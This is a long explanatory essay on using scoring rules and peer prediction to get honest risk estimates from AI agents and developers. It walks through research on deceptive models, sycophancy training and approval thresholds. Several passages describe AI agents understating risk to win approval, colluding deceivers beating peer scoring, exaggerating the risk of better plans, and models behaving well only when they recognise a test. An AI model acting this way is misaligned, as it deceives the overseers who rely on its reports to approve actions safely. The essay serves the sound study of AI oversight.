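Peer scoring has a longer record among human forecasters. *Reciprocal Scoring*, by Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), deals with questions nobody will be able to settle, such as what would have happened under a policy no government adopted. Forecasters earn more the closer their forecasts are to the median of a separate group of skilled forecasters, whose answers they can't see. If they expect that group to try hard and have no systematic bias, their best guess at its median is close to their own estimate of the truth.

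On questions that resolved, forecasters rewarded in this way were about as accurate as forecasters rewarded by outcomes. Karger and colleagues then applied the method to the effects of pandemic policies on deaths from COVID-19. These results are encouraging for forecasters who have no stake in the answer, but they don't show what happens when everyone in both groups would like the number to be low.

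The comparison group can also determine what someone reports. In the 2022 tournament described earlier, the median AI expert's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was about eight times the median specialist forecaster's. Someone who knew this and wanted the reward would give a much higher number when scored against the AI experts than when scored against the forecasters, whatever they believed.

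*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, by Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), tries to make the comparison forecast better informed. Forecasters report one after another, each seeing all the earlier reports, and after every report the market closes with a fixed probability. The last forecast then stands in for the outcome. The market uses the log score to score everyone against it except the last few forecasters, who need some other payment. The last forecaster has seen the most evidence. A rational forecaster expects a better-informed person's estimate to equal their own on average, because if they expected it to be higher, they would already have raised theirs. The last forecast is therefore an unbiased proxy of the kind described in the previous section. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium.

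Forecasters influence the number they are scored against, which is the weak point of this approach. Suppose a developer believes its model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe but reports 1%. If later forecasters have no information of their own and trust the developer, the market closes at 1% and the developer gets the best possible score. The honest equilibrium depends on later forecasters knowing enough to correct a false report, and they often know too little about what happens inside an AI company to do that.

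### A small model that scores larger ones

Language models can give long written answers, which none of the schemes above can handle directly. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, get round this by having another language model do the predicting. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. The algorithm takes one answer as the source and another as the target. A third model, called the expert, then gives the probability of the target's answer twice, first without seeing the source's answer and then after seeing it. The source's score is

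ln(probability after seeing the source) − ln(probability before)

Each participant acts as source with every target and every expert, and its total score is the sum of the results. The expert can also earn a score based on the log score of its predictions, which gives it a reason to state them honestly.

If our two checkers were the participants, a flag from one would raise the expert's probability of a flag from the other from 1.9% to 43.4%. By flagging, the first checker would score 3.13 if the second also flagged and −0.55 if it didn't. If the first checker found a problem, its expected score would be about 1.05 for flagging and −0.23 for saying "safe".

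Qiu and colleagues' first theorem, adapted from earlier work, assumes that all participants and experts share a prior. Honest answers and predictions are then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher reward on average. Their second theorem allows priors to differ, within a limit, as long as they all come from the same population of priors. With enough participants and experts, honesty is then an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount ε by lying.

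The theorem's guarantee can require many participants and experts. If there are four possible answers and the theorem's two limits on how far probabilities can vary are both 1, which allows a factor of about 2.7, the formula gives about 1,500 participants and as many experts to guarantee with 95% probability that lying gains at most 0.1 points. The main experiments used far fewer, so their results can't rely on this guarantee.

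For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions in subjects from mathematics to law and hid the correct answers from the algorithm. They first damaged Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. To try to repair it, they had four copies of the Llama model, one of them instructed to deceive, answer each question, and a small expert model with 0.135 billion parameters scored the answers. They then trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring one.

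Training on peer scores recovered most of the accuracy that the model had lost. It also worked better than training on ratings from a judge, a model that reads an answer and rates its quality directly. The judge had 7 billion parameters, fifty times as many as the expert that supplied the peer scores.

A second set of experiments tested how well the scores distinguish honest models from deceptive ones. When the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the size of the judge, the judge's ratings did worse than random guessing. Peer scores became more reliable as the size gap widened, and still worked when the participants were more than a hundred times the size of the expert. Qiu and colleagues explain this with a courtroom analogy. A weak juror has to rely on the informant, so a lie does much more damage to the juror's predictions, and therefore to the informant's score, than it would if the juror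 could work out the case alone.

The scores are still too noisy to rely on in a single case. Across pairings of expert and participant, the honest version of a model outscored the deceptive version on between 44% and 81% of questions. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics but −0.56 in general knowledge, and judging whether a migration is dangerous takes some of both.

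The theorems cover only a participant that lies while everyone else is honest. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a lone deceiver scored below the honest models, but when two or more participants were deceptive, the deceivers scored higher. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, the honest models still scored higher when two of the four deceived, and results were mixed when three did. In that setup, a participant that switched from honesty to deception generally lowered its own score, whatever the others did. Even so, an overseer can't rely on this method when all the available agents gain from the same understatement.

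### The Truth Serum as a training reward

Mytsyk and colleagues published a similar experiment in August 2026, aimed at sycophancy, the tendency to adapt answers to what the user seems to believe. For each true-or-false question, they drew 64 responses from one small model. Each response contained an answer and a percentage predicting how people would answer, and its reward was its Truth Serum score among the 64 responses.

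They prove that, in a large enough group, a response that follows the user scores lower on average than one that reports the model's own view, and that a group can't raise its information score above the honest level by agreeing on a common answering rule. As with the checkers, always saying the opposite scores the same as honesty, but they argue that a model that starts out mostly honest would have to pass through lower-scoring mixtures of the two to reach that rule.

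Training cut the share of answers that changed under user pressure from 23% to 4% and raised accuracy under pressure from 80% to 93%. A reward based on the correct answers did about as well. On the same questions, though, the training clearly reduced sycophancy in only two of five models. For one of those two, the researchers had to pick the training checkpoint by hand because the model later settled on giving the same answer with and without the pressure.

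The theory doesn't fully explain the success either. Rewarding only the prediction term reduced sycophancy almost as much as rewarding both terms, although the prediction term doesn't depend on the response's own answer. Rewarding only the information term made the model collapse onto a single answer. Each experiment also ran only once.

The reward encourages the model to report its own view. Mytsyk and colleagues note that if that view is wrong, training will preserve the error. They cite a warning by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues (2026) that polling language models brings no consistent gain in accuracy and can amplify misconceptions the models share. This kind of training might help a good deal when a coding agent thinks a migration is dangerous but tells its user what the user hopes to hear, although it wouldn't help if the agent hasn't noticed the danger.

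### From agreement to a probability of harm

Even when checkers are honest, an overseer still has to turn their answers into a risk estimate. With the rates in our example, a migration is harmful 98.8% of the time if both checkers flag it, 8.4% of the time if only one does, and about 1 time in 9,700 if both say "safe". The last figure assumes that the checkers' errors are independent. If the checkers are copies that make identical mistakes, the second "safe" adds no information, and the risk is about 1 in 980. An overseer that mistakes copies for independent checkers therefore understates the risk tenfold when both say "safe", even though both reports are honest.

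These calculations also assume a known harm rate, which the reports don't supply. Suppose the overseer sees only that each checker flags 1.89% of migrations and that both flag the same 0.82%. Those figures fit a harm rate of 1% with our original checkers, but they fit a harm rate of 4.4% equally well if each checker catches only 43% of harmful migrations and never raises a false alarm.

A third independent checker would separate the two explanations, since all three would flag 0.73% of migrations in the first case and 0.36% in the second. But no number of checkers can reveal a danger that none of them recognises. If another 1% of migrations destroy data through a fault that looks harmless to every checker, the true harm rate doubles while the flags, agreement and payments stay the same. To detect such a fault, the overseer needs some cases in which it knows whether the migration is harmful.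 If it creates these cases by planting faults, it can only plant the kinds it has thought of.

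## What happens when the report decides whether the action is approved?

An overseer usually asks how risky a migration is to decide whether to let it run. When an approval rule turns the agent's report into permission or a refusal, the agent has two incentives. It earns a payment for accuracy, and it also benefits from getting permission, through a fee, a better record or a reward for finishing the task, whether or not its report was right.

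### A forecaster with a stake in the decision

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor who asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain before booking a ceremony. She will hold the ceremony in the park if the chance is low and rent a banquet hall if it is high. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor rents it.

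Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the reported chance of rain is 50% or more, and the forecaster gets a $9 kickback when she does. She pays the forecaster $100 × (1 − Brier score). If the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 40%, an honest report earns $76 on average. Reporting 50% earns $75 on average plus the $9 kickback, so the forecaster reports 50%.

Boutilier fixes this by subtracting from the payment whatever the expert gains from the decision. If the mayor deducts $9 whenever she rents the hall, the deduction cancels the kickback and leaves the forecaster with the ordinary score, so 40% is again the best report. Boutilier proves that every payment that makes honesty optimal here has the same form, a proper score minus the expert's benefit from the decision.

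If a coding agent values approval at $9, the overseer would charge $9 for each approval. The overseer could instead pay $9 for each refusal, because only the difference in payoff between the two outcomes affects the report. Both versions have practical problems. A developer charged the full value of every approval would gain nothing from one, so it might not apply. Boutilier adds that an expert may prefer to stay silent if it expects to get the decision it wants by default.

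Paying experts when an action is refused keeps them willing to take part, but the payment to each expert can be as large as the difference between that expert's best and worst outcomes. The total grows in proportion to the number of experts. Such payments would also reward a developer for proposing dangerous releases just to have them refused. Boutilier advises decision makers to consult experts who have little at stake, who want the same decisions as they do, or whom they can require to report.

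### One report, two payments

Often the overseer can't change the payment at all. A developer may have fixed an agent's rewards in training long before a user decides whether to let the agent touch a database. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study this case, in which the overseer controls only the approval rule. An agent that believes the risk is p chooses the report r that makes this quantity as large as possible:

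γ × (chance of approval at r) − β × (misreporting cost of r)

Here γ is what approval is worth to the agent and β is the size of the accuracy payment. Under the Brier score, a false report lowers the expected score by (p − r)². Only the ratio γ/β affects the agent's choice. In the model, every report is scored, even when the action is refused, although a refused migration normally leaves no outcome to score.

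Every report will be honest only if approval does not depend on the reports. Suppose the chance of approval rises a little as the reported risk falls. If the agent lowers its report by a small amount d, it gains in proportion to d and loses in proportion to d² under the Brier score. Halving d halves the gain but quarters the loss, so the agent always benefits from a small enough understatement. With a sharp cutoff, agents far from it have no reason to lie, but those whose honest estimate is just above it gain by reporting a number just below it.

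Lovén and Tarkoma credit this part of the argument to Boutilier and others. They themselves show that the overseer can't avoid the problem by choosing a better rule, because any rule that leads to the best decisions also leads to some false reports.

Under the mildest rules, the probability of approval falls linearly as the reported risk rises. Suppose β is $100, γ is $9, and the overseer approves each action with a probability of one minus the reported risk. Every agent that believes the risk is above 4.5% then understates it by exactly 4.5 percentage points, and the overseer can add those points back. But the rule leads to poor decisions, because an agent that believes the risk is 90% reports 85.5% and still gets approval about one time in seven.

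An overseer normally wants to approve every action below some tolerable risk and refuse all the others. This is impossible if the chance of approval is a straight-line function of the reported risk. To refuse every action above the tolerable risk, the overseer must give every report above it zero chance of approval, because an agent that believes the risk is 70% can truthfully report 70% and get whatever chance that report carries. But a straight line that is zero over a whole stretch is zero everywhere, so the overseer would approve nothing.

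### The reserve report

In Lovén and Tarkoma's worked example, γ/β is 0.09, which matches the stakes of $9 and $100. The overseer breaks even on an action with a 40% chance of success, so it tolerates a failure risk of up to 60%. That limit would suit a job that saves $60 if it goes well and costs $40 to undo if it doesn't.

Suppose the overseer approves any report of 60% or less. An agent that believes the risk is 90% loses $100 × 0.3², or $9, by reporting 60%, which is exactly what approval is worth. Every agent that believes the risk is below 90% therefore gets approval, and the overseer approves jobs that usually go wrong.

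The overseer can prevent this by setting the bar below the risk it tolerates. It needs the report that an agent at exactly 60% would find only just worth making. That agent loses $100 × (0.6 − b)² by reporting b, and this equals $9 when b is 30%. Lovén and Tarkoma call this figure the reserve report. (They state it as a success probability of 0.7.) If the overseer approves reports of 30% or less, agents behave as follows:

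| Agent's belief | Cost of reporting 30% | Best report | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1, with nothing to gain | 20% | Approve |
| 40% | $1 | 30% | Approve |
| 55% | $6.25 | 30% | Approve |
| 65% | $12.25 | 65% | Refuse |
| 80% | $25 | 80% | Refuse |

The overseer approves exactly the actions it would approve if it could read the agents' beliefs, even though every agent that believes the risk is between 30% and 60% reports a false figure. Agents that believe the risk is above 60% report honestly because lying would lose them more than approval is worth. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the same method works for any strictly proper scoring rule, with that rule's misreporting cost in place of the square, as long as the accuracy payment is large enough. The overseer has to know the tolerable risk, the scoring rule and the ratio γ/β, but not how many of the proposed actions are dangerous.

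The overseer loses information. If the agents' beliefs are spread evenly, the jobs they rate at exactly 30% go wrong 45% of the time, and nobody can infer the belief behind a report of 30%. This is harmless if the overseer only has to approve or reject the job, but an insurer that used the same figure to set a premium would charge too little. Lovén and Tarkoma also warn against averaging such reports or passing them to someone else who will act on the number.

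The strict bar also works against agents that always tell the truth. If such an agent believes the risk is 50%, it is refused, even though the overseer would have wanted to approve its job. When both honest and strategic agents apply, no single bar sorts both groups correctly. A developer whose honest agent kept being refused would have a reason to train it to lie.

The chance of approval can rise gradually instead of jumping at the bar. In the example, it can rise in a straight line from zero at a reported risk of 45% to certainty at 30%, and agents still make the reports in the table. That is the gentlest slope that works. If the slope is gentler, agents whose risk is just below the tolerable level lower their reports only part of the way to the one that guarantees approval, so they are sometimes refused. The overseer loses little if the slope is only slightly too gentle, because near that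 point the loss grows with the cube of the shortfall in steepness.

A reserve report exists only if approval isn't worth too much. No agent can report a risk below zero, and an agent that believes the risk is 60%, the limit, loses $36 by reporting zero. If approval is worth more than $36, some agents above the limit will report zero, and no cutoff can exclude them while admitting the agents below the limit. The overseer can then use a lottery. If approval is worth $72, for example, it can approve a random half of the agents that report zero. Reporting zero is then worth $36 on average, so agents that believe the risk is above 60% report honestly, but the overseer rejects half of the good proposals.

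### A tolerable risk of 1 in 10,000

Few people would accept a 60% risk to a live database. If a migration is worth $100 when it goes well and losing the data would cost $1 million, the overseer breaks even at a risk of about 1 in 10,000.

Under the Brier score, an agent that believes the risk is 1 in 10,000 but reports zero worsens its expected score by 0.0001², or 1 in 100 million. For that penalty to offset the value of approval, β must be 100 million times γ. If approval is worth $100 to the operator, the overseer must put $10 billion at stake on each migration. Even then, approval requires a reported risk of exactly zero, so every approved agent has claimed to be certain that nothing will go wrong. With the earlier stakes of $100 for accuracy and $9 for approval, the lottery would approve about one safe proposal in nine million.

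The log score has no largest penalty, so some bar always exists. For a small tolerable risk t and a much lower bar b, the misreporting cost is close to

t × (ln(t/b) − 1)

Suppose the accuracy payment is $100,000 per point of log score, or 1,000 times the value of approval. The misreporting cost at the bar must then equal 1/1,000 of a point. Dividing this by t, which is 1/10,000, gives 10. That quotient is approximately ln(t/b) − 1, so ln(t/b) is about 11, and the bar b is about 0.0001 × e^(−11), or 1.7 in a billion.

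To get approval, an agent has to report a risk of no more than about 2 in a billion. Every agent with a belief between that figure and 1 in 10,000 gives the same report, so all the number tells the overseer is that the risk is below 1 in 10,000. The same calculation, without the approximation where the bar is close to t, gives these results for other stakes:

| Accuracy payment per point of log score (value of approval = 1) | Highest report that gets approval | Penalty if harm follows a report at the bar |
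|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 1 in 10⁴⁸ | 11,000 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 in a billion | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 63,000 | 110,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 16,000 | 970,000 |

The overseer needs penalties nearly a million times the value of approval to keep the approval threshold close to the risk it tolerates. With smaller penalties, the reports can no longer be read as probabilities. None of these thresholds would work in a training setup that treats every forecast below 1 in 1,000 as 1 in 1,000, like the news-forecasting one described earlier.

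Other proper scoring rules also need large penalties, because they can penalize a reporter for understating a risk only when harm happens. When an action's risk is at the limit, harm happens in one case in 10,000, so the penalty for understating it must be at least 10,000 times the value of approval.

Suppose a regulator set the same limit on a model's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and approval was worth $1 billion to the developer. After a catastrophe, a developer that had understated the risk would have to lose at least $10 trillion more than one that had honestly reported a risk at the limit.

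### Helpful, honest and always approved

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to agents that also choose what to do. A user might want an agent that picks the most useful action, reports that action's risk honestly and always gets approval. The paper proves that no agent can do all three if the most useful action is sometimes riskier than the approval rule allows.

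An agent can do any two of three things: propose the best action, report its risk honestly, and get approval. A coding agent could propose the best migration, report its risk honestly and accept a refusal. It could propose the same migration, understate the risk and get approval. Or it could propose a smaller, safer migration, report its risk honestly and get approval.

The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, since an honest report above the bar leads to a refusal. Under those definitions, choosing a safer migration is also a failure of helpfulness, although the overseer may have hoped for that choice. "Honest" here means honest about each action. Agent A in the first section, which gave every migration the average risk of 20%, was perfectly calibrated, but with a bar above 20% it would get approval every time, including for the two migrations that destroyed data.

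Lovén and colleagues tested the incentive on Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using 40 arithmetic tasks, 30 factual questions and 30 programming problems. The model wrote up to 32 answers to each task and reported a probability that each answer was wrong. A program then selected the answer with the highest payoff, a method called best-of-N selection. The payoff combined the Brier score with a bonus if the reported risk was low enough for approval. The limit for approval was 50%, 30% or 10%, depending on the run.

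| How the program chose | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| One answer, no selection | about 0.55 |
| Best of 32, accuracy only | about 0.27 |
| Best of 32, accuracy plus the largest approval bonus | about 0.39 |

Without a bonus, choosing from 32 answers improved the Brier score by 50%. With a bonus that counted four times as much as accuracy, the score was 41% worse than without it, but still better than for single answers. This is probably because the program used information about which answers were correct when choosing.

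The reports also clustered just below the limit, as the theory predicts. With a 30% limit, the model's real error rate was above the limit on 72 of the 100 tasks. On those tasks, the reported risk was between 20% and 30% in 66% of the selected reports, compared with 19% without selection. Choosing answers at random did not produce this clustering.

Lovén and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other small models, Gemma 2 and Yi, each with 9 billion parameters. All five of their predictions held on both, although the tendency for understatement to grow with the bonus was weaker than on Qwen. They had revised two of the five tests after settling on their plan, and they published both versions.

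The experiment confirms how the payoff works but shows much less about how agents behave. The worst possible Brier score is 1, so once the bonus is worth more than that, the program always picks an answer that qualifies for approval if there is one. The model wasn't trained on this payoff and had no chance to respond to it.

The researchers based the risk figures on the average probability that the model gave to each word fragment as it wrote, not on the model's own statements. They did this because they had asked the model to state its confidence in an earlier run, and it claimed to be certain for 93% of the selected answers. The average includes fragments that only serve the layout, so it partly measures how predictable the text is rather than how likely the answer is to be right.

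A larger model trained on such a payoff might learn to understate risk deliberately. Lovén and colleagues prove that, under the Brier score, training pushes an honest agent towards understatement if its reports vary symmetrically and widely enough for some to earn extra approvals. But when the cutoff is sharp, a small understatement reduces accuracy and gains nothing. If training explores only small changes, the agent could therefore stay honest even though a large understatement would increase its payoff.

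### Reducing what a lie is worth

The simplest remedy is to pay more for accuracy. In the example with a tolerable risk of 60%, raising the accuracy payment from $100 to $900 raises the bar from 30% to 50% and cuts the largest understatement from 30 percentage points to 10. A developer can also stop rewarding its agent for getting permission, but that may not be enough, because an agent rewarded for finishing tasks still gains from approval when a task requires it.

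Charging for approval, as Boutilier proposes, would make the reports honest. Lovén and Tarkoma show that the charge wouldn't improve decisions where a reserve report exists. It would be useful if an insurer also needed an honest risk estimate, or if the harm was so rare that a reserve report would require impractically large stakes. With exactly the right charge, even a $100 Brier payment would make honesty the best strategy at a risk limit of 1 in 10,000.

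At that limit, however, the scheme fails if the charge is wrong by even one cent. If the charge is a cent too low, agents that believe the risk is as high as 1% gain by reporting 1 in 10,000. If it is a cent too high, the overseer would approve nothing, because every agent that believes the risk is below the limit gains by reporting a risk slightly above it. Doing so saves the agent the cent and loses it at most a millionth of a dollar for the less accurate report.

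Boutilier gives general bounds for such errors. If the overseer knows what each possible result is worth to the expert to within δ, the expert can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. Boutilier suggests choosing a scoring rule that penalizes misreports most heavily near the cutoff, since a misreport elsewhere doesn't change the decision. Keeping the cutoff secret would also weaken the incentive to lie, but it wouldn't remove it, and an agent that applied every day could probably learn the cutoff.

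The reserve report also depends on the value of approval, though a small error in estimating that value does less damage when the tolerable risk is high. In the 60% example, the overseer set the reserve report at 30% because it thought approval was worth $9. If approval is really worth $16, agents that believe the risk is as high as 70% are approved. If it is worth $4, the overseer refuses agents with beliefs between 50% and 60%, which it would have wanted to approve.

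A developer that understates how much approval is worth to it gets a more lenient bar for approval. The overseer therefore has to elicit this value, as well as the risk estimate, from a reporter that gains by lying. For an AI agent, the value of approval comes from its training, which a user or regulator usually can't inspect.

Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, study reporters with private outside interests. They prove that if a decision depends at all on the reporters' beliefs, no finite budget for payments can rule out manipulation. The unavoidable distortion grows with the reporters' total outside stake divided by the budget.

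In one example, a city decides how much to spend on flood barriers from the average forecast of several experts, some of whom have ties to construction companies. The distortion falls as the number of experts rises, provided the total stake stays the same. That condition would fail for copies of one agent, because ten copies that each want approval have ten times the stake of one, which cancels the benefit of asking ten reporters.

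### Taking the decision away from the reporter

Lovén and colleagues propose two changes to how the overseer makes decisions. One is commitment, in which the overseer fixes in advance which actions the agent may take alone and sends the rest to a competent person. Their proof assumes that some technology also binds the agent to report honestly. It is hard to see what that technology would be, because the overseer can't observe the agent's beliefs.

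An overseer can enforce a list of permitted actions. For example, it could let scripts that only add columns run automatically and send every script that deletes data to an engineer. The agent then gains nothing by understating the risk, because its report no longer affects approval. But the overseer makes no use of what the agent has learned about a particular script. And the list helps only if the engineer has the time and knowledge to check the scripts properly.

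The other proposal is to have a separate model estimate the risk, reward it only for accuracy, and base approval on its estimate. The agent seeking approval for the migration then no longer submits an estimate that it could distort. Lovén and colleagues assume that the estimator has all the relevant information that the actor has. If it doesn't, an honest estimate can still miss the danger, and the actor gains by hiding incriminating details from the estimator.

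An estimator's accuracy score can also make its decisions look better than they are. If its estimates are typically off by two percentage points, its average Brier score worsens by only 0.0004, but any action whose risk is within about two points of the limit can be wrongly approved or rejected. Halving the error reduces that Brier penalty by three-quarters but wrong decisions by only about half. At a limit of 1 in 10,000, errors of two points would make the estimates useless.

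A company can separate its risk team from its product team by giving the risk team its own budget and paying it only for accuracy. But both teams still work for a company whose revenue depends on approval. Paying the risk team for accuracy helps only if the company passes the team's figures to the regulator unchanged.

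## What if a refused action leaves no outcome, or the reporter can change the outcome?

In the previous section, we scored every report, but a refused migration leaves no outcome to score. To isolate this problem, we assume for now that the agent's only incentive is its accuracy payment, so it gains nothing from approval itself.

### Warnings that nobody tests

Suppose the overseer runs a migration only if the reported risk is 30% or less, and pays $100 × (1 − Brier score) only if it runs. An agent that believes the risk is 90% earns nothing by saying so and $55 on average by reporting 30%, so it understates the risk. If the overseer instead charges $100 times the Brier score, the agent pays nothing when the overseer refuses the migration, so it does best to exaggerate every risk. Adding a constant to the payment is harmless when the overseer scores every report, but here it determines whether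 the agent wants the migration to run.

The overseer can correct this by paying a flat $79 for each refusal, which is what an agent that believes the risk is exactly 30% would expect to earn if the migration ran. An agent that believes the risk is 20% expects $84 from an honest report, so it prefers that to the $79. An agent that believes the risk is 40% would average only $75 by reporting 30%, so it accepts the refusal and takes the $79.

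The flat payment must be the same for every report that leads to a refusal. This follows from a formula in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012), which covers every payment rule that makes honesty a best strategy when the report affects the decision. An agent that believes the risk is 90% therefore has no reason to report 90% instead of 31% if both reports lead to a refusal.

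Refusals also keep honest mistakes from being discovered. An agent may put the risk at 40% for a type of script that destroys data only 2% of the time. The overseer then refuses all of those scripts, and neither of them learns of the error. If the agent makes the opposite mistake, the scripts run and the losses reveal it. The errors that go uncorrected will therefore mostly be overestimates.

### Choosing between two plans

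An overseer often chooses between several ways of doing a job. Suppose changing a table in place has a 50% risk of failure, and changing it through a copy has a 75% risk. The overseer runs the plan with the lower reported risk and gives the reporter the log score for that plan's report. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) takes these figures from Othman and Sandholm (2010).

If the agent reports both risks honestly, the overseer changes the table in place and the agent expects a score of −0.69. If the agent claims that the in-place change has an 80% risk, the overseer uses the copy, and the agent's honest report of 75% for the copy has an expected score of −0.56. The agent gains by exaggerating the risk of the better plan, which then never runs. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if the overseer always runs the plan that looks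 best.

When all the risks are below 50% and the overseer cares only about avoiding harm, the safer plan is also the more predictable one, so a lone agent has no reason to steer the overseer away from it. The conflict returns when plans differ in their benefits. An overseer might prefer a very useful change with a 20% risk of a brief outage to a nearly useless one with a 1% risk. Under the usual Brier payment, the agent expects $84 from the useful change and $99 from the useless one, so it gains by exaggerating the useful change's risk.

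Paying a forecaster for improving on an earlier forecast, as some prediction markets do, can reward false reports even at low risks. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows this with a company choosing between solar and wind power. In the database case, an earlier reviewer might have put the risk at 5% for the in-place change and 10% for the copy. The agent then finds a fault that raises the in-place risk to 40%. If it reports this honestly, the overseer uses the copy, and the agent earns nothing because it hasn't improved the forecast for the copy. If it also falsely claims that the copy has a 50% risk, the overseer changes the table in place, and the agent earns $12.25 on average for correcting the in-place forecast from 5% to 40%.

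### Running a refused action once in a thousand times

Chen and colleagues prove that a strict incentive for honesty about every plan generally requires the overseer to run each plan with positive probability. If two agents disagree only about a plan that will never run, they expect the same payment from any given report, so no payment rule can give them a reason to report differently.

Random choice alone isn't enough, because the agent would still care most about the plans likeliest to run. As with the random audits described earlier, the overseer therefore divides each score by the probability of running that plan. If plan a runs with probability qₐ and its report earns a proper score Sₐ, the agent's expected payment is

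sum over all plans of qₐ × (expected Sₐ / qₐ) = sum over all plans of expected Sₐ

The probabilities cancel, so the agent expects the same total as if the overseer had run every plan and scored every report. It can't gain by changing which plan runs. Chen and colleagues compare the overseer to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If students know that some questions are more likely to be graded, they neglect the others, unless the assistant gives the less likely ones proportionally more weight.

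Suppose an agent reports a 30% risk and the overseer refuses the migration, but still runs one in 1,000 refused migrations. When one runs, the overseer multiplies the usual payment by 1,000, so the agent receives $51,000 if data is lost and $91,000 if it isn't. The agent's average payment is still $79, but the standard deviation is about $2,560, compared with $18 if the migration always ran.

Chen and colleagues' general formula allows a less volatile payment. For a report of 30%, the overseer pays $79 whether or not the migration runs. If it runs, the overseer adds $12,000 when no harm occurs and deducts $28,000 when harm occurs. The standard deviation of the payment falls to $580, but someone must be able to pay the $28,000.

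Evidence also accumulates slowly. If an agent always reports 30% when it believes 5%, the evidence against it reaches 20 to 1 after about 15 trial runs on average, which means about 15,000 refusals.

The main drawback is that the overseer sometimes does what the agent has called dangerous. For example, an overseer might run one in every 1,000 refused migrations. If losing the data would cost $1 million and the risk of losing it is 30%, this policy costs $300 per refusal on average. If the same policy is applied to a model release with a 10% chance of catastrophe, each refusal carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe, as much as the regulator in the previous section would tolerate for a whole year.

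A regulator who believes the warning also has a strong reason to back out if the draw selects the refused action to be run. Chen and colleagues call this kind of commitment "possibly noncredible", and a developer that expects the regulator to back out has no reason to report an exact figure. Running only one in a million refused actions would reduce the danger, but payments would have to be another 1,000 times larger. Hudson adds that a model trained this way needs more data as the probability of running a refused action falls.

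Simulations suggest that learning agents may not always discover the lie that would benefit them when the overseer never tries the worse-looking option. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) had simple learners draw balls from two urns and report the chance that each was of the desired type. The learners' reports became accurate when the overseer chose the better-looking urn 90% of the time and the worse-looking one 10% of the time, and weighted the scores accordingly.

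When the overseer always chose the better-looking urn, most learners reporting alone still became accurate, but some learned to report the urn they knew less about as worse than they believed it was. As with a sharp approval cutoff, a learner that explores only small changes can miss a larger lie that would earn more reward. When three learners reported in turn, the first exaggerated and took most of the reward, but the later ones corrected its figures, so the final reports were accurate. Each learner had only a dozen adjustable weights, so a large language model might find lies that these learners missed.

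### Testing on a copy of the database

An overseer who can't accept live trials can run every refused migration on a copy of the database and score the report against what happens there. The agent then scores best by forecasting what will happen on the copy. If it knows of a fault that appears only while customers are using the database, it might believe the live risk is 30% and the risk on the copy is zero, and it would score best by reporting zero.

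The overseer could treat the copy as an unreliable alarm and correct for its error rates, as described earlier. It can measure those rates by running each approved migration both on the copy and live. But the agent thought those migrations were safe, so the refused ones may have different faults, and the measured rates may not apply to them.

For a new AI model, the equivalent of the copy is a test environment. A model that recognises the test may behave better there than it would after release. Releasing the model to a few hundred users gives more realistic evidence but exposes them to some of the danger. Live trials of refused actions are easiest to defend when someone can undo the damage, but an overseer most needs reliable warnings about irreversible harms.

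### Giving the agent a share in the result

Some overseers will insist on always taking the action that looks best. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study this case. An expert recommends an action and forecasts its results, the overseer follows the recommendation, and the expert's payment depends on the forecast and the outcome. They prove that the overseer can give the expert a strict incentive to reveal the best action and its expected value to the overseer, but no other feature of the forecast.

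Rewarding any other kind of accuracy would make the expert favour actions with predictable results. For example, the best plan might have four equally likely outcomes, while another plan is certain to end badly. Under the version of the Brier score that Oesterheld and Conitzer use, an honest forecast scores 0.25 on average for the best plan and 1 for the bad one, so an expert rewarded by this score would recommend the bad plan.

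Every payment that avoids rewarding bad advice is equivalent to giving or selling the expert shares in the overseer's project. If the overseer sells shares at steadily rising prices, the expert buys until the next one costs more than it expects a share to pay out. The overseer can infer the expert's estimate of the project's value from the number of shares it buys, and owning them makes the expert want the project to succeed. With several experts, the overseer shouldn't let any of them bet against the project, because that expert would gain from giving bad advice.

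When the overseer cares only about whether a harm happens, they can work out an action's risk from its expected value. With one set of share prices, the agent then receives $100 × (1 − Brier score), minus a flat $100 if the harm happens. An honest agent that recommends a plan with risk p expects $100 × (1 − p)², which is $90.25 when the risk is 5% and $0 when the harm is certain. Subtracting a fixed amount after a harm doesn't change which report is best for the agent, although multiplying the penalty does, as we saw earlier.

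If benefits matter too, the shares no longer reveal the risk. A plan that saves $100 with no risk has the same expected value as one that saves $1,100 with a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 million, so an expert paid in shares has no strict reason to reveal which plan could lose the database. Hudson adds that the overseer must state how much it values every possible outcome, which is often difficult.

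### Reports that change the risk

A report can also change the risk of an action that goes ahead. If an agent warns that a migration is dangerous, the user may check the script more carefully, which makes a loss less likely. Researchers call this performative prediction.

Suppose the real risk is 30% if the agent reports zero, and falls by half a percentage point for each point the agent reports. If the agent reports r, the real risk is

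f(r) = 0.3 − 0.5r

Only a report of 20% still matches the agent's belief after the user has heard it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use such a fixed point, where f(r) = r, as their standard of honesty.

The Brier score doesn't lead the agent to that report. Its expected penalty is

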